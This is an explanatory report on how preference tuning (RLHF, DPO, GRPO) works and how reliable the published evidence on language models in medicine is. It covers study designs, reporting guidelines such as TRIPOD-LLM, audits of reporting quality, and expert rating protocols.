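# How reliable is the published evidence on preference-tuned language models in high-stakes domains?

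## Preference tuning and the papers that test it

Preference tuning trains a language model further on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. It is one of the later steps in making a chat model such as ChatGPT, and since late 2023 few developers have released a competitive chat model without it. Doctors, lawyers, psychologists and the researchers who study their work have been testing these models on professional tasks. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies in that field alone between January 2022 and September 2025, or more than three a day.

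Many of these studies concern high-stakes uses, meaning those where an error does serious harm that is hard to undo. The same profession can have both high-stakes and low-stakes uses. In medicine, a chatbot that tells a man with crushing chest pain to wait until morning may kill him, while one that garbles the parking directions in his appointment letter will make him late. In law, a missed filing deadline can end a claim for good, but a supervising lawyer can fix a clumsy sentence in a first draft in a minute. The European Union's AI Act has a legal category of high-risk systems, and *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it includes many health care applications. For reading a paper, the severity and reversibility of errors are a more useful test than the legal category, because they direct attention to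 the worst answers. An average score can hide those answers. If 99 answers earn five points out of five and one dangerous answer earns a single point, the average is still 4.96.

### How developers turn a text predictor into a chat model

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

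The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them token by token. Later developers followed the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

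Imitation shows a model what a good answer looks like, but never that one answer is worse than another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual training formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a person prefers one answer depend only on the gap between the two scores:

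$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Next, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model has learned from the kind of answer that the SFT model writes, and its scores become unreliable for text of a very different kind. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,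 write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

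This goal has no term for truth. The reward model learns what a particular group of people liked, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team had screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which is expertise in medicine or law. Accuracy can still improve. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so SFT may account for part of the improvement.

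### DPO and GRPO

RLHF needs a reward model and a delicate round of reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It starts from a mathematical fact: for any reward function, the model that best meets the goal above has a known form. It gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

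$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make as small as possible:

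$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of human comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ are the same as in RLHF.

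At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss on any pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. The loss doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is correct, so if the raters chose a fluent answer with the wrong dose in it, DPO makes that answer more likely.

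*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which goes back to reinforcement learning but needs less computation than standard RLHF. Standard RLHF trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares them with each other. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely and the others less likely.

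The reward can come from a source other than human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model whose training data depended on whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. If a paper reports only that it used "GRPO", readers therefore can't tell what the algorithm rewarded. Lambert treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as a separate stage from SFT and preference tuning. Current chat models commonly go through all three.

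### Two kinds of applied paper

Applied papers test a language model on a task from a profession, and they come in two kinds. In a tuning paper, researchers train a model for the profession and then test it. For example, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, applied nine versions of DPO to two medical models that read images and found that the gains over SFT were inconsistent. In a chat-model paper, researchers put questions to an existing product, without training it further, and score its answers.

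The great majority of papers in the medical literature study chat models. The 142 studies in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* used language models 219 times, and only three of those uses involved a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning is more common in studies that use patient records. Of the 40 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, 30 used only ready-made models, six fine-tuned a model on pediatric data, and four did both. OpenAI's products made up 65.7% of the models tested in the literature that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

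Even a search for adapted models turns up little preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) screened 998 records and kept 35 studies. Seventeen relied on retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt), seven mainly on fine-tuning, and 11 combined methods. DPO and reinforcement learning were eligible, but the review's fine-tuning category consists of SFT and variants that need less compute, and there is no separate category for preference tuning. These counts cover only medicine, and the mix may differ in law or mental health.

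The imbalance limits what the literature can show about preference tuning itself. A paper that tests a chat model can show how well the product handles a task, but not what preference tuning contributed, because the product also reflects its pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, any training on verifiable rewards and the software around the model. Comparing ChatGPT with Google's Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since the two differ in all of these. A study that isolates it has to compare the same model before and after preference tuning, with the same prompts and raters.

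Ouyang and colleagues could make that comparison because they had built every stage. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt better, the SFT model better still and the RLHF model best. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over plain GPT-3, but only 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Researchers who used plain GPT-3 as their only baseline (the alternative against which they measure a model) would have credited training with an improvement that a better prompt provides with little effort. A hospital team that tests ChatGPT cannot make the same comparison because it has no access to the model's earlier stages.

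### The parts of a typical paper

An invented example shows how a chat-model paper is structured. A hospital team wants to know whether a chatbot could answer patients' messages. It collects 100 patient questions and gets a reply to each from ChatGPT and from one of the hospital's physicians. Three doctors score all 200 replies for quality on a five-point scale. ChatGPT averages 4.2 and the physicians 3.8, with a p-value below 0.05. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is ready to help answer patient messages.

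This design is ordinary. All 24 studies in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-written patient information, tested ChatGPT, and 13 used small expert panels, typically of two to five people. A hundred questions is a fairly large sample, given that at least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had samples below 30. The design also resembles a well-known real study of 195 patient questions, described by Patel and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's 78.6% of the time.

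The invented paper's conclusion depends in part on each element of its design. Real messages from the hospital's patients would be rambling and incomplete, while questions from a public website may already be in the model's training data. "ChatGPT" is a product whose underlying model changes over time. The hospital team also ran each question only once, although the same question can draw a different answer on a second try. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to fix the model version and run each case repeatedly.

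The result depends on three doctors' ratings, so it matters whether they knew which replies came from the chatbot and how the team defined "quality" for them. If a reply was warm and complete but wrong, one doctor might give it a four for its tone and another a two for its content, and the average score of three would reflect neither judgment. It also matters which physicians the chatbot was compared with, because those who write quick replies between appointments are a different baseline from those with time to write. Another option, such as the hospital's existing leaflets, might have been better than both the chatbot and the physicians.

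The statistics are weaker than they look. The 600 scores cover only 100 questions, and all of them reflect the marking habits of the same three doctors. McKinney and colleagues warn that a p-value below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is large or clinically meaningful, and nobody has shown that a difference of 0.4 points on this scale changes anything for a patient. Readers also tend to take the paper's reference list on trust, and another team should be able to repeat its method.

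The last claim, of readiness, is about something the team never observed, since no patient read a reply, acted on it or came to harm. *Accountability for large language models in health care* similarly points out that near-perfect scores on licensing-style tests do not establish readiness for the varied, back-and-forth work that fills most of clinical practice. Most of the published evidence is indirect in this way. Of the studies that Chen and colleagues found, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Another 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials.

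### Reporting quality, study quality and truth

A paper like this can be criticized for how much it discloses (reporting quality), how well its design could answer the question (study quality), or whether its conclusion is right (truth). Suppose the hospital team publishes every question, reply, prompt and score, along with the exact model version, and the files show that each reply was labeled with its source. The reporting is excellent, but the study is weak because a doctor who admires or distrusts chatbots could score the replies accordingly. Suppose another team hides the source, trains its raters and repeats every run, but leaves the model version and rating instructions out of the paper. That study may be good, but readers can't tell whether it is. Either team's conclusion could be right, the first by luck and the second because of good design, though even a well-designed study can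 reach a wrong conclusion if it happens to draw an unrepresentative set of questions.

Published audits too often confuse incomplete reporting, weak study design and poor model performance. Patel and colleagues rated their 35 studies with PROBAST+AI, a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. They placed 25 at high risk, nine at unclear risk and one at low risk. Studies were rated "unclear" because they left out key details of the analysis. The "high" ratings mostly reflect design flaws, such as the lack of any test on data from elsewhere, though incomplete reporting also contributed. Neither rating means that the models performed badly.

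Among 247 health care studies, Matsuoka and colleagues found 143 that reported results on accuracy, two on privacy and none on security. They describe this as a gap in reporting rather than evidence of poor performance. They also checked whether studies that disclosed more had different results. They scored each study's transparency from 0 to 5, with one point each for naming the model, giving its version or date, stating the sample size, comparing at least two models and reporting at least two metrics. Excluding the studies that scored below three changed the average results by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

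The test is mild, since its five items are easy to satisfy and 186 of 242 studies passed. Even so, it gives no support to the idea that poorly reported studies produce systematically higher scores. It also doesn't show that the scores are right, because well-documented and badly documented studies can share the same design flaw. A count of missing items measures only how much a reader can check, so finding out whether the results hold takes other work, such as recalculating the numbers, tracing the references or rerunning the study.

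## What papers disclose, and what reporting guidelines ask for

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must disclose so that readers can judge and repeat the study. Medicine has many, including CONSORT for randomized trials and TRIPOD, introduced in 2015, for studies of statistical models that diagnose a disease or predict its course. The EQUATOR Network, an international effort to improve the reporting of health research, keeps a library of them. Authors usually complete the checklist before submitting a paper, noting the page that covers each item, and publish it as a supplement.

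The older checklists fit language models poorly. A conventional risk calculator needs no prompt and always gives the same output for the same patient data, whereas a chat model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt and partly on chance, and judging it may take a panel of doctors. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) also lists preference-based training among the methods that earlier guidelines did not cover.

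### How experts wrote TRIPOD-LLM

Gallifant and colleagues started with a draft that a steering group and an expert panel expanded to 64 candidate items. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously. Between March 1 and April 23, 2024, they sent the list to 56 people, and 26 completed the survey. Respondents rated each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". The steering group and the panel then met online and discussed the items that fewer than half of the respondents had called essential, until nobody had anything to add.

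A Delphi process usually has several rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and reconsider their own. Gallifant and colleagues describe only one round, call the process expedited, and concede that its speed may have narrowed the range of views. Of the 26 respondents, 14 were in North America and 20 worked in AI, clinical informatics or a related field. The checklist thus records what a few dozen specialists thought readers needed in the spring of 2024. Such a survey can't show that disclosing a particular item helps anyone catch an error.

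The list is a living document. A panel is supposed to meet every three months to revise, merge, split or retire items, and authors should cite the version they used. The first version appeared as a preprint on July 25, 2024, and in *Nature Medicine* on January 8, 2025.

### What TRIPOD-LLM covers

TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems (a diagram in the same paper starts from 59). Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. Whether the others apply depends on the study's design and the model's task. The four designs are building or heavily fine-tuning a model, developing new methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model as part of a clinical workflow. The tasks include classification, summarization, translation and answering questions at length.

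The invented hospital study of patient messages would count as an evaluation of an existing model on long-form question answering, so the researchers could skip the items on building a model. They also wouldn't have to say whether they had registered the study or written a protocol, because those items apply only to evaluations within a clinical workflow. That exemption is generous, since without a protocol readers can't tell whether the researchers chose their measure of quality before or after seeing the scores.

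**Version and dates.** Every study must give the model's name, version and last date of training. Evaluations of closed models must also give the date on which the researchers used them. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) points out that a product name is not enough, because the model behind it can change. An exact version tells readers which model produced the result, but that model may no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it names were unavailable when checked on August 17, 2026.

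Authors must describe where their training, tuning and test data came from and give the dates of the oldest and newest text. The dates help readers look for contamination, which occurs when the training data already included the test questions or their answers. For example, if a model's training data run to 2023 and it is tested on quiz cases that a journal published in 2019, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Cases written after the training cutoff don't have this problem.

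**Prompts and settings.** Authors who prompt a model must explain how they designed and selected the prompts and what data they used to develop them. A team that tries 20 wordings on its test questions and reports the best one has fitted the prompt to the test, and its score will be too high for new questions. A further item covers sampling settings. A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

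$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model is choosing between two tokens and one scores a point higher, it picks that one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A reader who knows neither the temperature nor the number of attempts can't tell whether a correct answer was typical or lucky. Oddly, the item on settings covers every design except evaluation within a clinical workflow, where a hospital would find the settings most useful. A study can have more than one design, however, and a team that also classifies its study as an ordinary evaluation has to report the settings.

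**Evaluation.** When scoring requires judgment, authors must report the assessors' qualifications, relevant demographics and instructions, and how closely the assessors agreed. Authors must also explain how they compared the model with other models, people or another standard. Evaluations of existing models must connect their metrics to the intended use because, according to Gallifant and colleagues, most automated scores for free text measure its overlap with a reference text and can miss invented facts and omissions.

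Evaluations must also specify the intended user and how much autonomy the model has. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's replies contain a dangerous error. All of those errors will reach patients if the chatbot sends its replies directly, but many may not if a nurse reads every reply first. The accuracy figure is the same either way, so readers need to know which arrangement is intended.

TRIPOD-LLM also covers preference tuning. Researchers must report the alignment strategy, such as RLHF or DPO, and its goals, such as helpfulness or honesty. They must also describe the evaluators and the instructions, data and interface used for evaluation. But these items apply only to studies that build models or develop methods. According to a note under the checklist, researchers who use an existing model should cite what its developer has published or state that the information is unavailable.

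A completed reporting checklist can omit preference tuning entirely. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) marks the checklist item on fine-tuning and RLHF "N/A" because the researchers only prompted general-purpose models. This follows the rules, but the models' developers had almost certainly used preference tuning, and the entry gives no information about whose preferences they used or what they rewarded. Most applied papers in medicine test ready-made chat models, so even full compliance with TRIPOD-LLM would give readers little information about preference tuning.

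### MI-CLEAR-LLM, CHART and FLAIR

TRIPOD-LLM is the broadest of several checklists for medical studies of language models. Three others have a narrower scope:

| Checklist | Year | Studies covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2024 (preprint), 2025 (journal) | Health care studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model | 19 items, 50 subitems |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | 2024 | Studies of a model's accuracy in health care | 6 items |
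| CHART | 2025 | Studies of chatbots that give health advice | 12 items |
| FLAIR | 2026 | Radiology studies of language models | 32 items |

MI-CLEAR-LLM concentrates on the details needed to repeat a test. Authors must report how they handled randomness, the exact text of the prompts, and whether each question had its own chat session. Separate sessions matter because a model can use anything earlier in the same conversation, including its answer to the previous case. Authors must also say whether the test data were independent of the training data.

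CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) is the natural choice for the invented hospital study. It emphasizes archiving responses and reporting potentially harmful ones. An archive is particularly useful because readers can still examine the answers after the model is gone. The EQUATOR Network lists six journals that published CHART simultaneously, including *JAMA Network Open* and *BMC Medicine*. FLAIR appeared in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Its developers reviewed 57 radiology studies and then had 20 experts settle the list, which also covers implementation and risks. In February 2026, Mese and coauthors added REFINE, another consensus checklist for medical studies of language models and other large general-purpose models.

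The checklists all cover the model version, prompts and test data. A paper that reports these well will meet much of any checklist, so the choice of checklist matters less. Frameworks such as QUEST separately address how raters should do their work.

### What papers disclose

The most detailed audit comes from radiology. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, searched two medical databases for studies of language models in radiology published between November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and the end of 2024. They checked the 246 studies they found for key elements of TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. The audit's last author also helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM. In a trial run on 29 papers, the reviewers agreed on 97% of the entries. The table gives the share of studies that met each element, overall and before and after July 25,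 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared.

| Element | All 246 | Before (124) | After (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Examples or parts of prompts only | 32.9% | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| No prompts | 26.0% | 22.6% | 29.5% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
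| Sampling settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |
| Comparison with human readers | 19.1% | 14.5% | 23.8% |

Every study named its model, but nearly three quarters didn't give the exact version, and a quarter gave no prompts. Among 93 studies on the writing or processing of radiology reports, only 20 gave both the version and the date of access. Only 56 of the 246 studies stated how many times the researchers asked each question. In 51 of those, they asked more than once, and 28 of the 51 analyzed how consistent the answers were. For the other 190, readers can't rule out that the researchers asked several times and kept the best answer, although nothing in the audit suggests that they did.

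Missing dates are a particular problem because many teams used public data. Of 109 studies that tested models on radiology cases, 71 took their cases from public datasets, and none of them reworded the material. Without a model's version and training date, readers can't check whether it could have been trained on those cases.

Suh and colleagues give two figures for the share of studies that report sampling settings and don't explain the difference. The abstract and main table give 16.7% (41 studies), while the results text gives 13.8% (34 studies) for what seems to be the same list of settings. The discussion uses the lower figure for temperature alone, so seven studies may have mentioned some other setting but not temperature. Few papers report these settings by either count.

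Some of the low percentages reflect study design rather than poor disclosure. The 19.1% for human comparison, for example, is the share of studies that made such a comparison. Of the 47 studies that did use human readers, 20 mentioned whether and how the readers were blinded, which does measure disclosure. Settings are a mixed case, because researchers can usually set the temperature when they reach a model through its application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses, but not when they type into a chat website. Only a quarter of the radiology studies mentioned using an API, so many of the others may have had no settings to report, though they could have said so.

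Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, found similar gaps in kidney medicine. They applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies, 13 of them on patient education. Most studies explained their background and aims adequately, but many left out details of the model and prompts. Descriptions of the data were often incomplete, and few studies shared code or addressed fairness, bias or practical use. The table of study characteristics lists two studies with no stated sample size.

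Incomplete reporting seems to persist even in high-impact journals. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 159 medical studies from the top tenth of clinical journals by impact factor, in which only 15.1% clearly reported how they had dealt with randomness. A later audit checked the same papers against the rest of MI-CLEAR-LLM. It found that 49.1% gave the wording of their prompts, 50.9% gave the dates of their queries, and only 13.2% made clear whether any test data had also been used in training or in refining the prompts.

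That audit judged that 96.9% of papers reported the model's version, compared with 27.6% in the radiology audit. The two audits probably counted different things, since reporting is unlikely to be that much worse in radiology. The name "GPT-4" distinguishes a model from GPT-3.5, but OpenAI released several dated versions under that name. An auditor who requires a dated release will therefore fail most papers, though nearly all would pass if "GPT-4" counted as a version.

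Software engineering shows the same split. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) accepted only specific releases or dates, such as "2024-05-13", and found them in 16.43% of papers. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) counted a specific version for 65 of 69 research tasks done with the help of language models. The researchers whose work these reviews cover are computer specialists, so a lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain the missing versions in medicine. In the first review, 69.93% of papers gave at least one sampling setting, about four times the share in radiology. That review also proposes a reporting guideline for software engineering. TRIPOD-LLM is specific to health care, but its items on versions, prompts and raters would suit a study of contract review or tax advice just as well.

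### Do guidelines change what authors report?

In the radiology audit, the share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after TRIPOD-LLM appeared. This was the only difference between the two periods that remained significant after correction for the team's 27 comparisons. The team also describes a rise in formal ethics approval as significant, but its p-value of 0.01 is above the corrected threshold of 0.002. Part of the fall in full prompts occurred because more papers gave only samples. The share that gave at least some of their prompts fell much less, from 77.4% to 70.5%.

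The comparison can't show that the guideline failed or backfired. The last papers in the audit came out in December 2024, five months after the guideline's preprint and before a journal had published it. Papers published in September 2024 had often been written and submitted months earlier, before the guideline was available. Suh and colleagues sorted papers by publication date instead of submission date, and acknowledge that this makes the guideline's effect hard to measure.

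The kinds of study changed as well. Artificially generated test data became less common, and among the studies of radiology reports, data extraction grew from 22.6% to 39.1% of the topics. Either shift could have affected how many authors published their prompts. There was also no comparison group of similar papers that the guideline did not cover. Within each period, prompt reporting showed no significant trend, though five months is too short to expect one. The other two medical audits can't help answer this question, because Unger and colleagues ran their search on July 21, 2024, four days before the preprint appeared, and the 159 papers from leading journals had all come out by June of that year.

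A fair test would use papers submitted well after January 2025 and compare journals that require a completed checklist with journals that don't. The evidence from 2026 doesn't meet that standard. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviewed eight studies. None published its prompts in full, and one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026) reviewed 31 studies on the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Of these, 23 described their prompts well enough to repeat them, but only three fully reported their settings. Reviews published in 2026 can include papers written long before, so these counts are weak evidence about current practice.

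Some authors have used the checklists. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested a chatbot in a primary care clinic, includes a full TRIPOD-LLM form. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), a study of nutrition advice, follows CHART and reports the access route, date and location of its queries. McKinney and colleagues write that many journals now require reporting guidelines. These examples don't show how common good reporting has become, because authors who attach a checklist might have reported carefully anyway.

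Past adherence to the original TRIPOD gives reason for modest expectations. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2025) examined 53 studies of models that predict the course of COVID-19. On average, the studies met 34% of the items in TRIPOD or its AI version. The machine learning studies did worst, at 28%, but the AI version came out in 2024, too late for papers from the height of the pandemic. The studies that used conventional statistics, to which the 2015 checklist applied, still averaged only 38%. Median adherence was higher, at 74.2%, in the 19 studies covered by *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* (2026).

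Part of that gap may come from disagreement among scorers. *AID-RT* (2026) describes a study in which six researchers independently applied TRIPOD and the risk-of-bias tool PROBAST to ten radiotherapy papers and agreed no more often than expected by chance. The high agreement in the radiology audit suggests that this is less of a problem for simple factual items, such as whether a paper gives an access date. Overall adherence scores deserve less trust because they also include items that require judgment, such as whether a paper describes its data adequately.

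### The box-ticking objection

Critics can argue that checklists teach authors to fill in forms, and completed forms give this argument some support. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* (2026), the form attached to one chatbot study, has "N/A" next to the item on providing a study protocol. Every study either had a protocol or didn't, and readers can't tell which from "N/A". The corresponding item in TRIPOD-LLM prevents this by requiring authors who had no protocol to say so.

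In the hospital study that marked RLHF "N/A", the form's description of item 6a differs from the published guideline. The form lists the model's name, version and "dates of inference use", meaning the dates on which the researchers ran the model, whereas the guideline calls for the last date of training. The form's wording may come from a later revision, but a reader who wanted the training date to check for contamination would find the item completed with no mention of that date in its description.

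The best answer to the objection is that readers can easily check a completed form. They can turn to the page it cites and see whether the prompt is there. Disclosed gaps are useful too. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) marks some TRIPOD-LLM items "Partial", notes what is missing and warns that the list is not a complete attestation. The hospital study used the item on output quality to state that its task, generating hypotheses, has no gold standard. Without the form, the study might have omitted this important limitation.

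Checklists can also help before a study begins, and McKinney and colleagues recommend using them at the design stage. This timing matters a great deal for language models because some omissions can't be fixed by the time a paper is ready to submit. A team that didn't record the model version on the day of the test may be unable to recover it a year later, and a team that used only one rater can't report agreement between raters.

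Someone still has to check the forms, and journals are short of reviewers' time. Language models might do some of this work, but their assessments can differ. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) found such differences when they had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the same 20 randomized trials against 37 points from CONSORT. Newer models may agree more closely, but an editor would need evidence of that before rejecting a paper based on a model's assessment.

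An accurately completed TRIPOD-LLM form can still leave out a serious flaw, and Gallifant and colleagues say that the guideline is not a quality appraisal tool. Its published items cover the assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement, but none mentions whether the assessors knew which answers came from the model. The hospital team could therefore complete every applicable item without disclosing whether its doctors knew this.

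## Scoring by human experts

When a model answers in free text, someone usually has to read and rate the answer. In medical papers, this is most often a doctor with a scoring form. The rater protocol sets out who scores the answers, what scale and instructions they use, and what they know about where the answers came from.

Two reviews show how researchers usually have people score model answers. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, examined 142 studies and used them to write QUEST, a framework for planning, running and scoring human evaluations. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, examined 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers. ChatGPT appeared in 70 of them, so the review almost entirely covers how people score ready-made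 chat models.

### Recruiting the raters

Panels are small, and their members tend to have similar training. Of the 71 studies, 22 used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. The review gives no panel size for the other three. In 51 of the studies, all the raters were clinicians from the same specialty.

Panels are smallest where errors are most dangerous. In the literature that Tam and colleagues reviewed, studies of clinical decision support used a median of two raters and 22 answers, compared with four raters and 48 answers for patient education. Tam and colleagues suggest that raters qualified to judge clinical decisions are harder to find and more expensive. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, a sample of 22 has an 80% chance of containing none of them.

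QUEST recommends six raters and at least 130 answers for clinical decision support. That is a clear improvement, but if 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, a sample of 130 would still include none of them 27% of the time. The recommended sample sizes come from the 75th percentile of the reviewed studies, so they reflect what the more ambitious teams managed rather than how many answers it takes to find rare errors.

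Expert scoring takes a lot of time. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), physicians needed about ten minutes to read a patient's notes and score one AI-written summary. At that pace, six raters would need a total of 130 hours to each score 130 summaries, though short chatbot replies should go faster. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores in a comparison of 48 summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis* also found that seniority made no difference. Samples this small can miss real differences, but neither result gives a reason to prefer one eminent specialist to three ordinary ones.

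Raters should also be suited to judging the quality they score. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians judged how easily patients would understand an answer, though patients should judge that themselves. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) divided the work more sensibly, with five physicians scoring answers to 30 public health questions for accuracy and potential harm, and ten lay people scoring the same answers for ease of understanding and trustworthiness. This division is uncommon. In *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 24 studies involved patients or the public, although all 24 tested material meant for them.

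### Training and scale anchors

A scale anchor describes what a particular score means. Without anchors, one doctor in the invented hospital study might give a three to any reply that leaves something out, while another gives threes only to replies that contain a mistake.

Five-point scales were the most common in the 71 studies, but others ranged from three points to 12, and many teams wrote their own scoring rules. Five studies didn't define the qualities they scored. Others defined "usefulness" differently, so Yang and colleagues had to classify it as relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study. Only 12 studies asked raters about potential harm.

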